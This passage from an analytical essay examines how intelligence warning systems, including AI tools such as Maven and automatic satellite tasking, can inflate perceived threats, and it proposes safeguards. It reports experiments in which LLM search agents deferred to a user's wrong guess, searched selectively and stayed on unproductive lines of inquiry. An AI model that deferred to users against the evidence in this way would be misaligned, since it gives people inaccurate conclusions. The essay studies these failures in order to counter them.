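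The table shows how much the wrong guess reduced three rates, in percentage points: correct answers, trials in which the agent's searches returned any evidence against the guess, and trials in which the agent opened such evidence. A negative number means the rate went up. The tenth model is missing because too many of its responses failed.

| Model | Correct answers | Counter-evidence returned | Counter-evidence opened |
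|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find the opposing evidence. Qwen3-Next usually found it but often didn't open it, while GLM-5 and Haiku opened it almost as often as before but gave more wrong answers. The remaining three models showed no detectable harm, so such agents don't inevitably search selectively.

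GPT-5.6 Luna often put the guessed name in its query, and the search tool matched words, so the tool returned documents containing that name. Xiao and Yu point out that the model therefore may not have preferred supporting evidence. In a collection loop, an agent that searches for "attack preparations" because its last report mentioned them will receive more reports about them, whether or not it prefers supporting evidence.

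Telling agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis had mixed results. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened opposing documents about as often as before. MiniMax opened them more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. An office that required its agents to consult both sides would still need to check whether their conclusions improved.

In a collection loop, the hypothesis often comes from the system's own previous estimate rather than from a user. When Xiao and Yu asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent than when a user offered a guess. Deference to the user may partly explain the difference.

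Earlier work could also keep an agent on an unproductive line of inquiry. In a separate test, agents received a record of ten steps along a line that led nowhere. Qwen3-Next then switched to a productive line in 23.5% of trials, compared with 87% after an equally long record of irrelevant work. Seven other models showed smaller effects, of 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax showed none. Describing the earlier work as someone else's made no detectable difference, so a new agent that reads an old agent's files could persist with the same unproductive line.

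These experiments do not test whether agents treat copies of one report as independent evidence. A similar experiment could test this by giving some agents four reworded copies of one mistaken document and others four documents with separate origins. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), by Jhaveri and colleagues, instead examines confirmation bias when models test hypotheses and receive feedback, which is closer to Wason's task.

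Software can record every query a search agent makes and every document it opens, which is an advantage over human observers. An office could use that record to tell when a rise in alarming reports came only from more searching.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have let a warning system choose what information to collect over many rounds while the true threat stayed the same. Xiao and Yu's agents answered single questions, and in the crisis simulations the danger changed as the players acted. An experiment that met both conditions would not be especially difficult to run.

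Each participant could run a simulated watch office for 30 rounds. In every round, the computer would check some indicators, each with a 5% chance of showing up for a harmless reason, and the participant would estimate the probability of an attack. For half the participants, a higher estimate would make the computer check more indicators in the next round, while for the rest it would always check 100. Half of each group would see only how many indicators showed up, and the other half would also see how many the computer had checked.

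If people ignore collection effort, their estimates should rise most when those estimates control the checks and they see only the positive results. If estimates rose just as much when people could see the number of checks, recording collection effort would not be enough to fix the problem.

To measure the loop gain, the researchers could add a few false positives in the fifth round of randomly chosen runs, then track how long perceived threat stayed above its level in the other runs. With a gain of 0.5, the excess would halve each round. Gains of 0.9 and 1 would be hard to tell apart in the first few rounds, but after 20 rounds about 12% of the excess would remain with a gain of 0.9, and all of it with a gain of 1.

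Some runs would need to include real preparations for an attack. Otherwise, participants could do well by always predicting peace, and the researchers could not tell whether more sceptical participants also missed more attacks. The same design would work with intelligence analysts and with search agents, which could complete thousands of runs.

The hardest thing to reproduce would be pressure from superiors, such as the KGB chairman's insistence that nobody miss a real threat. Researchers could imitate it by deducting much more pay for a missed attack than for a false alarm. They should then ask participants for a probability and, separately, whether they would raise the alarm. Participants might raise the alarm sooner without changing their estimate, as they should under the smoke detector principle, or they might come to believe an attack was more likely.

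## Artificial intelligence in military warning and intelligence collection

American intelligence agencies and their contractors have built most parts of a collection loop into software. Public documents describe programs that detect something unusual in one sensor's data and point another sensor at it. The documents contain much less information about whether anyone accounts for the additional collection when estimating the threat.

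### Tipping and cueing

*Tipping and cueing* means using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor to the same place. In *An Automated Tip-and-Cue Framework for Optimized Satellite Tasking and Visual Intelligence* (2025), a *tip* identifies a place and time worth looking at, and a *cue* is the imaging task that follows. The process goes like this:

1. A sensor that covers a wide area in little detail detects something, such as a ship where ships rarely sail.
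2. Software works out which other sensors could look at the spot soon, and chooses the best one.
3. The software sends a tasking message to that sensor's operator.
4. The chosen sensor takes a closer image, and a person or a program examines it.
5. Whatever turns up may become the next tip.

Riverside Research's *Analytic Orchestration* describes a 2025 prototype framework that automates sensor selection and tasking messages for commercial satellites. The framework also generates tips from earlier satellite images, so one round of collection can start the next without a person requesting it.

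Cueing normally reduces false alarms. Suppose the wide-area sensor flags 50 harmless sites, and a close look mistakes a harmless site for a threatening one 5% of the time. If each site gets one close look, only two or three false alarms remain. But if the software returns to each site ten times and files only the positives, about 20 of the 50 sites will have at least one positive on file. The full log would show about 25 positives in 500 looks, which is the 5% rate expected if every site is harmless.

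### Software that directs satellites

The clearest official evidence of software steering collection comes from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the American government. Its capabilities guide (NGA, 2025) describes using AI to provide "tip-offs and alerts to systems, collectors, and analysts". The guide presents this as current practice, so software output already reaches the people and machines that collect intelligence. NGA also describes drawing on staff expertise to make "deliberate decisions" about where to point its best sensors. The guide describes real-time coordination of collection across all the satellites as a future role for a joint centre with the US Space Force.

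The closest official description of a whole collection loop is of Sentient, a research programme at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs America's spy satellites. According to talking points from 2016 (NRO, 2019), Sentient takes in data, interprets them, identifies gaps and arranges collection to fill them. It also uses past intelligence to "anticipate potential courses of actions of adversaries". Analysts take part throughout, but tasking and collection can happen "at machine speed". NRO's *Sentient Program* justifies the automation by saying that requirements were growing while staff numbers fell.

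If Sentient directed satellites to places it had seldom observed, it would weaken a collection loop by continuing to check areas that worried analysts neglect. If it directed them mainly to find missing evidence of a threat that analysts already feared, it could strengthen the loop. The declassified papers do not show which it does, or whether Sentient ever moved from research into daily use.

Later statements are less specific. In Defense One's *NRO, Awash in Satellites and Their Data, Hopes AI Can Help* (2023), Chris Scolese, director of the National Reconnaissance Office, said that the office wanted to use AI to manage its satellites better. More recently, ExecutiveGov reported him saying that the office already uses AI and automation to deliver data from several kinds of source, which does not in itself change what the satellites look at.

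Commercial firms are more open about wanting to close the loop. In an interview with Defense One (2024), the satellite company Maxar described a future in which "the images themselves can be driving more tasking". A year later, Maxar announced Sentry, software that combines intelligence sources and can task several companies' satellites to watch a developing event. According to Defense One (2025), US government agencies were already getting help from parts of it. These are Maxar's claims about its own product, and they don't establish that the agencies used the automatic tasking.

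### The Maven Smart System

Palantir builds the Maven Smart System, the American military's flagship AI platform. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. The platform combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024.

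Every American combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at over 100,000, double the figure in January. Another official credited Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran.

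Officials have mostly shown Maven being used for targeting. In public demonstrations, the software labels a possible target on the screen, a person selects it, and the system ranks the available weapons. The user can then order a strike and watch the result through surveillance feeds. A detection in Maven can therefore influence what sensors look at next, though in these demonstrations a person makes the choice. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a demonstration quoted by DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) that the project began with using AI to "tip and cue the right systems" so that people would not have to stare at screens for 16 hours a day.

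An error in identifying a target may not change anyone's estimate of whether a war is coming, but Maven also handles the sort of material that warning offices read. CSIS describes language models that search thousands of detections for patterns over time and help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day and that Marines now file their situation reports through it.

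### Forecasting attacks

Raven Sentry was an experimental warning tool that American forces in Afghanistan used until their withdrawal in 2021. It forecast insurgent attacks from open sources such as news reports and commercial satellite images. Thomas Spahr, an army colonel who had served there in intelligence, wrote in the journal *Parameters* in 2024 that its forecasts were about 70% accurate by October 2020. The tool was roughly as accurate as human analysts and much faster.

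An alert of this kind gives commanders a reason to send a drone, so it could easily affect collection. The loop would still have been weak, because people report an attack on a town whether or not a drone is overhead. Raven Sentry's makers could therefore check its forecasts against events that did not depend on the forecasts for their discovery. They also had many past attacks to learn from. A system that warns of nuclear attack would have neither advantage. (Raven Sentry could have underrated the danger instead, if defenders reinforced a town after an alert and the attackers stayed away.)

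US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, has talked mostly about what AI could do. According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, Admiral Richard Correll told an intelligence conference that AI can give leaders more warning by flagging signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them. He expects it to support decisions and war games but not to replace people in key decisions. He also said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology.

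Maven is in every combatant command, so Strategic Command must have it, but what it is used for there is not public. NORAD, the missile-warning command, told DefenseScoop that it wants to expand its use of Maven for homeland defence. Neither fact shows that Maven is used to judge whether missiles are on the way.

### The lesson people draw from Soviet systems

In *Software Once Led Us to the Precipice of Nuclear War*, Silicon Valley entrepreneur Steve Blank presents the Soviet computer program RYAN as a warning to the Pentagon. By his account, RYAN scored American and Soviet strength, used reports from spies, and "reinforced existing fears" until Soviet leaders expected an attack. He worries that modern systems will find patterns that aren't there, fail to explain their conclusions, and inherit their builders' assumptions.

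His history merges the VRYAN model with the RYAN reporting programme, and historians doubt that either one frightened the leaders as he describes. He therefore loses his best example of a machine inflating an alarm. His point about assumptions still holds, because VRYAN was built on the assumption that American superiority would tempt the United States to attack, and no amount of accurate data about oil or steel could have corrected that.

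Imbrie and Buchanan rely on firmer history in *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, an extract from their book *The New Fire*. They describe Petrov's false alarm and Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as the Dead Hand. In a crisis, Perimeter would monitor for signs of a nuclear attack, such as tremors and radiation, and test its links to the General Staff. If it detected signs of an attack and could not reach the General Staff, it would pass the decision to launch to a junior officer in a bunker. Imbrie and Buchanan draw three themes from these cases: governments feel they need speed, they automate to get it, and automated systems tend to fail.

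Neither Petrov's false alarm nor Perimeter involves a collection loop. The false alarm did not depend on any earlier fear in Moscow, and Perimeter's sensors would have been looking for an attack that had already happened. Both cases are good evidence against trusting one machine too much, but showing that alarm can reinforce itself requires a further argument about how modern systems collect and combine evidence.

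### Why AI could inflate alarm

A loop with a gain of 1.1 doubles the perceived threat in about seven rounds, which is seven weeks if a round takes a week and seven hours if it takes an hour. Faster rounds leave less time for anyone to notice the increase, but they do not turn a loop that settles into one that runs away.

Automation can also cause machine detections to outweigh independent evidence. Detections multiply with the number of sensors, while public announcements and neighbours' warnings do not. In the model of patrols in two areas, when residents' reports had 10% of the weight, 62% of patrols went to an area with 52.4% of the crime. If discoveries increased tenfold and reports stayed the same, the weight on reports would fall to about 1%, and that area would get about 90% of the patrols. An office that corrected for how much it searched would avoid this.

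Real attacks are too rare to train a warning system on, so designers may have it look for anomalies instead. According to the NRO's *Sentient Program White Paper* (2019), one aim of the programme was to "catalog normal patterns and detect anomalous behaviors". Such a catalogue can only contain what someone has already observed. For example, a satellite that photographs a base once a week at noon might miss lorries that have moved there every night for years. If a scare then leads the satellite to start taking infrared pictures at night, the system will flag the lorries as an anomaly because they are not in the catalogue, and the scare will appear to have been justified.

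When the weights are opaque, an officer who sees only a rising score can't tell whether the base or the schedule has changed. The problem predates AI. The KGB's catalogue had no weights, and nobody could inspect how an officer in Moscow combined its entries in his head.

The public evidence is strongest on shared systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate data-analysis tools. NATO allies use it too. Maven relied on Anthropic alone for its language models, and a senior Pentagon official has since promised never again to depend on a single model. Suppose two headquarters use separate image-recognition models, and each model mistakes a fuel lorry for a missile launcher at 5% of harmless sites. If the models' errors are independent, both will be wrong at only 0.25% of those sites. If both headquarters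 use the same model on the same images, both will be wrong at 5%, and a commander may take their agreement as confirmation.

NGA's guide points to a similar risk in text. The agency uses millions of its own reports to train models that help with research and report writing. If the training data later includes reports written with these models, repetitions of an old error could look like evidence for it.

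People might catch such errors, but Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, doubts that putting a person in charge is enough, because of automation bias. One of her examples is the *Vincennes*, whose crew she says trusted a system that had wrongly identified an airliner as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues say instead that the crew overrode a correct identification. Until someone settles what the system showed, the case is poor support for a claim of either too much trust or too little.

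### Why AI could calm it

Much of the damage in a collection loop comes from collection effort that goes unrecorded, and automatic tasking creates records. Each cue can leave a log of the sensor, place, time and result, including searches that found nothing. This is the same kind of visit log that makes the correction in the patrol model possible. Sentient's white paper lists awareness of the system's own available sensors and performance among its intended features.

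Software could also solve the problem of the officer who reads his newspaper more suspiciously than he did last year. A program that uses the same settings for 6 million pages a day applies the same scrutiny to each one, so the office only has to record how many pages the program processed. Fear of the KGB's chairman doesn't affect a program's results either, and Kania accepts that algorithms could in some cases reveal and reduce human biases.

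A shared platform makes copies easier both to spread and to trace. The intercept about refuelling bombers reached a watch office five times. If all five items had carried a link to the original recording, software could have merged them instantly, which a clerk with five paper reports could not do. This would work less well when a newspaper story rewords a leak or an agency hides its source.

AI could also give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If AI gathered the data, an analyst could check a dozen harmless explanations for a troop movement, such as an exercise, a flood or a change of garrison. This would help most with warning of an attack weeks ahead. After a missile is launched, software can save some of the minutes people spend on analysis,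 but the missile's flight time still limits how long they have.

The earlier warnings Correll describes would also help if leaders used the extra time to check them. Early signs are usually weaker, so a system that flags them will probably raise more false alarms unless it also becomes better at telling real threats from false ones. Imbrie and Buchanan suggest that Chinese leaders worry most about missing an attack and might therefore choose a system that raises more false alarms.

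Better tracking of missiles can increase the threat they pose, even when the tracking is perfectly accurate. Imbrie and Buchanan mention reports of a secret American programme that uses AI to track North Korea's mobile launchers. A government that expects its missiles to be found has good reason to put them on higher alert, and the American system could then detect a real increase in readiness.

### What the public record supports

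Detections can already trigger new collection tasking, as the pessimists say, though the optimists are also right about what the technology could record. Neither side can cite a published test of how threat estimates change after many rounds of automatic cueing. NGA is piloting a scheme to accredit its AI models at four levels, based on their use and autonomy. Even if a model passes an accuracy test on single images, it could still mislead an office that keeps only its positive results.

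In targeting, at least, the evidence so far favours those who doubt that the time AI saves will go to more careful thought. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On the first day of the war with Iran, Maven helped American forces strike over 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. The military seems to have used much of the saved time to strike more targets rather than to think more about each one. CSIS believes that Maven speeds up decisions without loss of rigour, but officials quote the number of targets struck, not the share that the software identified correctly. A warning office under less pressure might use the time differently.

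No public source appears to document a self-reinforcing alarm in a current military system, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. To the system's operators, such an alarm would look like a run of genuine detections, and an agency that did recognise one would probably classify the finding. When DefenseScoop asked how commands were using Maven, the Pentagon declined to comment, "citing operational security", and Strategic Command referred questions to the Pentagon.

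Nearly all the information an outsider would need to measure the loop gain is secret. The public does not know which estimates can trigger collection without a person's approval, how often those estimates are wrong, whether analysts see the results of collection that found nothing, or how much of the training data comes from the systems' own earlier output. Even less is public about China. Kania wrote in 2018 that the Chinese military was developing its own automated data fusion and command support.

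## Safeguards in collection, organisation and diplomacy

A warning office can lower its loop gain without knowing how large it is. The collection loop continues only if several steps in a row go wrong, so a safeguard at any one of them weakens the whole cycle. The office can change where it looks, what it requires before it accepts a sign, or how its analysts weigh the signs, and its government can change how it responds to the result. All of these safeguards have drawbacks, usually delays or missed detections, and the evidence for several of them is limited.

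### Looking where nobody is worried

An office can protect part of its data from its own forecasts by reserving a fixed share of its observations, whether by satellite, patrol or agent, for sites chosen at random from all those it could observe. The forecasts don't influence where these observations are made, so the observations serve the same purpose as residents' reports in the models of policing.

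Suppose a service can photograph 1,000 sites a month and wants to know how often missile launchers are out of their garages. It finds a launcher out at 5% of the sites its software picks, compared with 1% of all sites. If the software picks all 1,000 sites, the service finds about 50 launchers. If the service chooses 100 of the sites at random instead, it finds about 45 launchers at the 900 sites the software picks and one at the random sites, a loss of 4 finds, or 8%. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the service would drop the sites the software ranked lowest.

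In return, the service slowly learns the base rate. One find in 100 random looks is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. After a year, the service would have about 12 finds in 1,200 looks, which narrows the range to 0.5–1.7%.

The service can use random looks to help explain a doubling in directed finds, from 45 a month to 90. If launchers are out twice as often everywhere, the next year's random looks should produce about 24 finds instead of 12, an increase the service would probably notice. If they still produce 12, either activity has risen only at the sites on the software's list, or the software and analysts have become better at spotting launchers or more prone to count doubtful sightings. This comparison doesn't help in a sudden scare, because a week's 25 random looks would probably produce no finds even if the danger had doubled.

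Random patrols also prevent runaway feedback in the earlier model of two areas with crime rates of 11% and 10%. If the police split a tenth of their patrols evenly at random, without correcting the crime tally for the number of patrols in each area, the higher-crime area ends up with about 68% of patrols instead of all of them. To reach the correct 52.4%, they must also make that correction or estimate the two crime rates from the random patrols alone.

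Sampling can't show how often nuclear attacks happen, but it can show how often their indicators appear in ordinary weeks.

A fixed timetable serves much the same purpose as a lottery. It also lets analysts easily compare this November with last November, when the same annual exercise was under way. But an adversary who learns the timetable can move the launchers between visits.

An office could test whether anxious analysts are studying photographs harder than they did last year by slipping in unlabelled photographs from a calmer year. If the analysts now find more launchers in the same pictures, they have become more suspicious, and the danger may not have increased.

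The reserve for random collection is hardest to defend in a crisis, when commanders will want every satellite pointed at the enemy, so someone outside the warning office should have to approve any diversion of it. The case for random collection rests on mathematics and the long record of random selection in surveys and medical trials. No warning service appears to have published a trial of random collection.

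### Two kinds of sensor

*Dual phenomenology* is the rule that an attack warning needs two kinds of sensor that detect different physical signals. A satellite detects the heat of a missile's engines, and a radar detects radio waves reflected off the missile. Sunlight can trigger a false detection by the satellite, and a flock of geese can trigger one by the radar, but neither can trigger both.

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live computers. A large attack appeared on displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's bombers and land-based missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, and none had detected a launch. The alarm lasted only a few minutes, but in that time fighters and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off, without the president on board.

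The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty computer chip in the equipment that carried NORAD's assessments to the other command centres. According to *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), NORAD checked the circuits by constantly sending a message that gave the number of incoming missiles, and the chip inserted the digit 2 at random. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, a duty officer ordered bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

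NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later because none of its sensors had detected anything. The crews soon shut down their engines but stayed in their aircraft. Then the false readings returned, and one display showed 220 missiles as having already landed. By one official account, all the command posts were convinced that the data were wrong, yet an officer upgraded their conference call to the level meant for assessing serious threats. The Pacific commander's airborne command post took off two minutes later. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

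Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false readings came back and the bomber crews started their engines again. Within four minutes, NORAD denied that an attack was under way, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for another 13 minutes.

In September 1983 the error came from the sensors themselves, when Soviet satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as one missile launch and then four more. Ground radars detected nothing, but they couldn't see over the horizon, so at first this was no evidence either way. Kania describes how Petrov reasoned that a real American strike would involve far more than a few missiles. He reported a false alarm, and his superiors accepted his report. The same reasoning would probably have failed in 1979, because that simulation was designed to look like a Soviet attack and only the original sensor data could expose it.

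Two instruments are independent only if the same mistake can't affect both. In June 1980, screens at several command centres showed missiles, which might have looked like confirmation, but all the numbers had come through the same faulty equipment. On 6 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's 6, and a reserve centre's 2,020. This mismatch was a clue to the fault, because a real attack should have produced roughly the same number everywhere.

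Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each raise a false alarm in one hour out of every thousand. If their faults are independent, both will raise one in the same hour about once in a million hours. If one false alarm in ten comes from software they share and sets off both systems, these joint false alarms will happen about once in 10,000 hours. Even a small shared part can make false confirmation a hundred times as common. After the second alarm in June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software.

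Shared data can have the same effect, for example when two programs learn to recognise launchers from the same mislabelled photographs. Shared assumptions are harder to remove, and adding another radar won't correct them. According to the 2023 study of the June 1980 alarms, if staff assume the enemy may attack at any minute, this assumption will dominate both their checklists and their judgement.

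Requiring two sensors to confirm an attack can also mean missing more real ones. If each sensor detects 95% of real attacks and their failures are independent, both will detect only about 90%. The second sensor may take minutes to report, and an attacker who can jam or destroy one kind of sensor could block the warning altogether.

The rule gives less protection against a collection loop, because the signs that feed such a loop are often real. A second observer at a London blood bank would only have confirmed that donors were queueing. Evidence about why they were there would have helped more. In 1983, Rainer Rupp could supply that kind of evidence from inside NATO headquarters.

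### Signs that count against an attack

RYAN's catalogue listed only signs of a possible attack. A balanced list would also include things that a country preparing to attack would be unlikely to allow, such as home leave for missile crews or long repairs to missile submarines.

Suppose a government preparing an attack would cancel home leave 80% of the time, and that it cancels leave in 10% of ordinary weeks. If a warning office puts the chance that an attack is being prepared at 3%, a cancellation should raise its estimate to about 20%, and leave going ahead should lower it to about 0.7%. An office that looks only for cancellations will never lower its estimate when leave goes ahead.

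A warning sign and its absence can't both raise the estimated probability of a threat. The current estimate must equal the average of the estimates the office would reach after seeing the sign and after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each result is. An office can test its list of warning signs by writing down, before it looks, what it will conclude if a sign doesn't appear. The Stasi came close to failing this test in 1986, when it proposed to treat an unusually normal routine as a warning sign.

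An enemy can fake reassuring signs too, so the ones that deserve the most weight are those that would actually weaken an attacker. Granting troops leave is easy to do and to reverse, but a submarine dismantled in dry dock can't go to sea next week.

Listing such signs is not enough if nobody dares to report them. According to Gordievsky, KGB officers sent Moscow alarming information that they did not believe. A better report form would separate what the officer saw from what he thinks it means, and headquarters would accept "nothing to report" without sending a reminder.

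Operators in a bunker also need a way to act on doubts about a warning. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* suggests that a checklist option for distrusting the display might have helped. Without one, officers who thought the missiles were imaginary still followed the steps for real ones.

Officers who are free to express doubt can also easily use it to avoid blame. If every report carries the same disclaimer, headquarters learns nothing from the disclaimer. Asking officers for probabilities helps, because headquarters can check their smaller predictions, such as whether an exercise will end on Friday, even if it can never check their estimates of the chance of a nuclear attack.

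### Testing rival explanations

The best-known method for weighing such signs is *analysis of competing hypotheses*, devised by Richards Heuer, who spent his career at the CIA. It goes roughly like this:

1. List every reasonable explanation before judging any of them.
2. Put the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side.
3. Mark whether each item of evidence is consistent with each explanation.
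4. Give little or no weight to evidence that fits all of them equally well.
5. Favour the explanation with the least evidence against it, even if another has more in its favour.
6. Check whether the conclusion depends on one or two items that could be false or planted.

The KGB and the Stasi mistook NATO's alert procedures for evidence of a planned attack. Heuer's method guards against this mistake because the procedures fitted attack and defence equally well, so they would have counted for almost nothing in his table.

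The experimental evidence is disappointing. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced people's bias towards their favoured explanation, but only among those with no experience of intelligence analysis. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) compared analysts trained in the method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probability estimates were slightly less accurate.

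Two simple statistical corrections worked much better in that experiment. Making each analyst's probabilities consistent with one another, then averaging the analysts' answers, cut the average error by 61%. Averaging works best when people have made different mistakes, so an office that tries it should collect the estimates before the analysts discuss them.

The 2018 experiment does not settle whether Heuer's method is useless for warning. Its analysts received a set of possible answers and all the relevant figures, while a warning office may fail because nobody thought of the correct explanation. The method's first step, listing possible explanations, might help with that. But a completed table alone is not a good reason to trust an estimate more, and filling it in takes hours that an office may not have.

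### The risk of rejecting the truth

In its 1990 review of the war scare, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked analysts to state how probable each explanation was and how much danger the United States would face from wrongly rejecting it. The Board called this a *comparative risk assessment*. Twice in 1984, American intelligence estimates had said that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence had never justified such confidence, and that the analysts had explained away facts that did not fit.

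It offered three explanations for Soviet behaviour. The leaders might have been using propaganda and deception to slow American rearmament. They might have been exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle in the Kremlin and a need to excuse the state of the economy. Or they might really have believed that the United States was seeking enough superiority to strike first.

Suppose an analyst in 1984 had given these explanations probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. A report with only the most likely explanation, propaganda, would omit the 15% chance that the Soviet leaders were frightened. In the Board's format, the president would see that chance and also learn that wrongly dismissing Soviet fear could contribute to a war, whereas wrongly dismissing propaganda might lose him some public support for new missiles. He could then avoid frightening moves without having to believe that the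 Soviet leaders were probably frightened.

The officers running Able Archer did roughly this when they chose not to respond to the unusual Soviet alert. The Board credited them with good instincts, since nobody had given them guidance on what such an alert might mean. The Board was not asking for rival teams or more footnotes recording dissent. It doubted that any simple reorganisation would produce better estimates, and thought they would improve only if political leaders insisted on it.

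The Board's proposal could easily have justified RYAN, though. In Moscow, an American first strike might have looked improbable, but wrongly dismissing it would have been disastrous. The precautions differ, because Washington could respond to Soviet fear by being less threatening, while Moscow could respond to a possible American attack by putting forces on alert, which might frighten Washington. The assessment therefore needs a third entry for each explanation: the damage from acting on it if it is false. The office must also keep the probability separate from the stakes, or an explanation will start to seem likely because it is frightening. Nobody appears to have tested the Board's format in an experiment.

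### Who may act on an alarm

Human officers prolonged the alarms of June 1980, and the study of those alarms concludes that a human in the loop guarantees very little. Governments often promise that a human will make the final decision, but automation bias weakens that safeguard. A collection loop weakens it further, because even a careful person making the decision may be looking at an estimate that many earlier rounds of searching have inflated.

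Reserving decisions for people would do more good earlier in the process. A government can specify who may add to the list of indicators, point more satellites at a target, or raise the alert level of its forces. In 1980 a single duty officer could send bomber crews to their aircraft without waiting for a conference.

Where events move too fast for people to approve each step, Kania proposes an equivalent of circuit breakers to stop escalation beyond expected limits. In a warning office, if the threat estimate doubled in a day without new evidence from outside the loop, a breaker might hold automatic collection at its existing level until someone had reviewed the rise. The breaker would also trip in some real emergencies, so someone would have to be on duty at all times to reset it.

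In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their commitment covers that final decision but not the software that produces warnings, and neither country gave the other a way to check compliance.

A broader promise followed in November 2026, when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that the two leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision made by AI and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions", as reported in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI" is short for superintelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI). The Chinese version is vaguer, with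 China's official news agency saying that Xi had called on both countries to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes in a headline that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. The word "involved" could describe an officer who checks the raw radar data or one who approves whatever appears on the screen. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said the field still lacks concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war.

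### Telling the other side

Diplomacy can weaken the loop between rivals by giving each a harmless explanation for what it sees, for example through advance notice of military exercises. Under the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American governments agreed to give at least three weeks' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops. A rule based on troop numbers was badly suited to a command-post exercise such as Able Archer. A more useful rule would cover rehearsals of nuclear decisions of any size.

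The Board suggested in 1990 that the United States review how it manages its military exercises and intelligence collection. Announcing an exercise reveals something about a country's procedures. A dishonest government can also announce one as cover for an attack, as the Soviet Union's use of manoeuvres in 1968 might suggest. An announcement is more useful if it includes details the other side can check, such as the date when aircraft will return to their usual bases.

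Current arrangements between the largest nuclear powers are limited. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. In 2023, Russia said it would keep to a separate 1988 agreement under which the two countries notify each other of ballistic missile launches. In Shenzhen, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

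A hotline lets a government ask what a movement means, but neither country in Richardson's equations can do this. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963. A hotline works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter had shot down a Chinese balloon. In a speech at the White House in September 2026, Xi said that the two militaries should keep up regular dialogue and improve their crisis communication, according to News India Times' *China and US must hold line of no conflict, no confrontation* (2026).

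Reassurance over a hotline is weak evidence by itself, because a government planning a surprise attack would also deny it. As with exercises, the most useful message is one the other side can verify with its own satellites.

The newest link is a planned channel for reporting AI incidents. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set it up and to hold further talks by November, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). By 11 November the dialogue had begun, but the channel was apparently unfinished. Bessent still said the two countries "are establishing" it, in remarks carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

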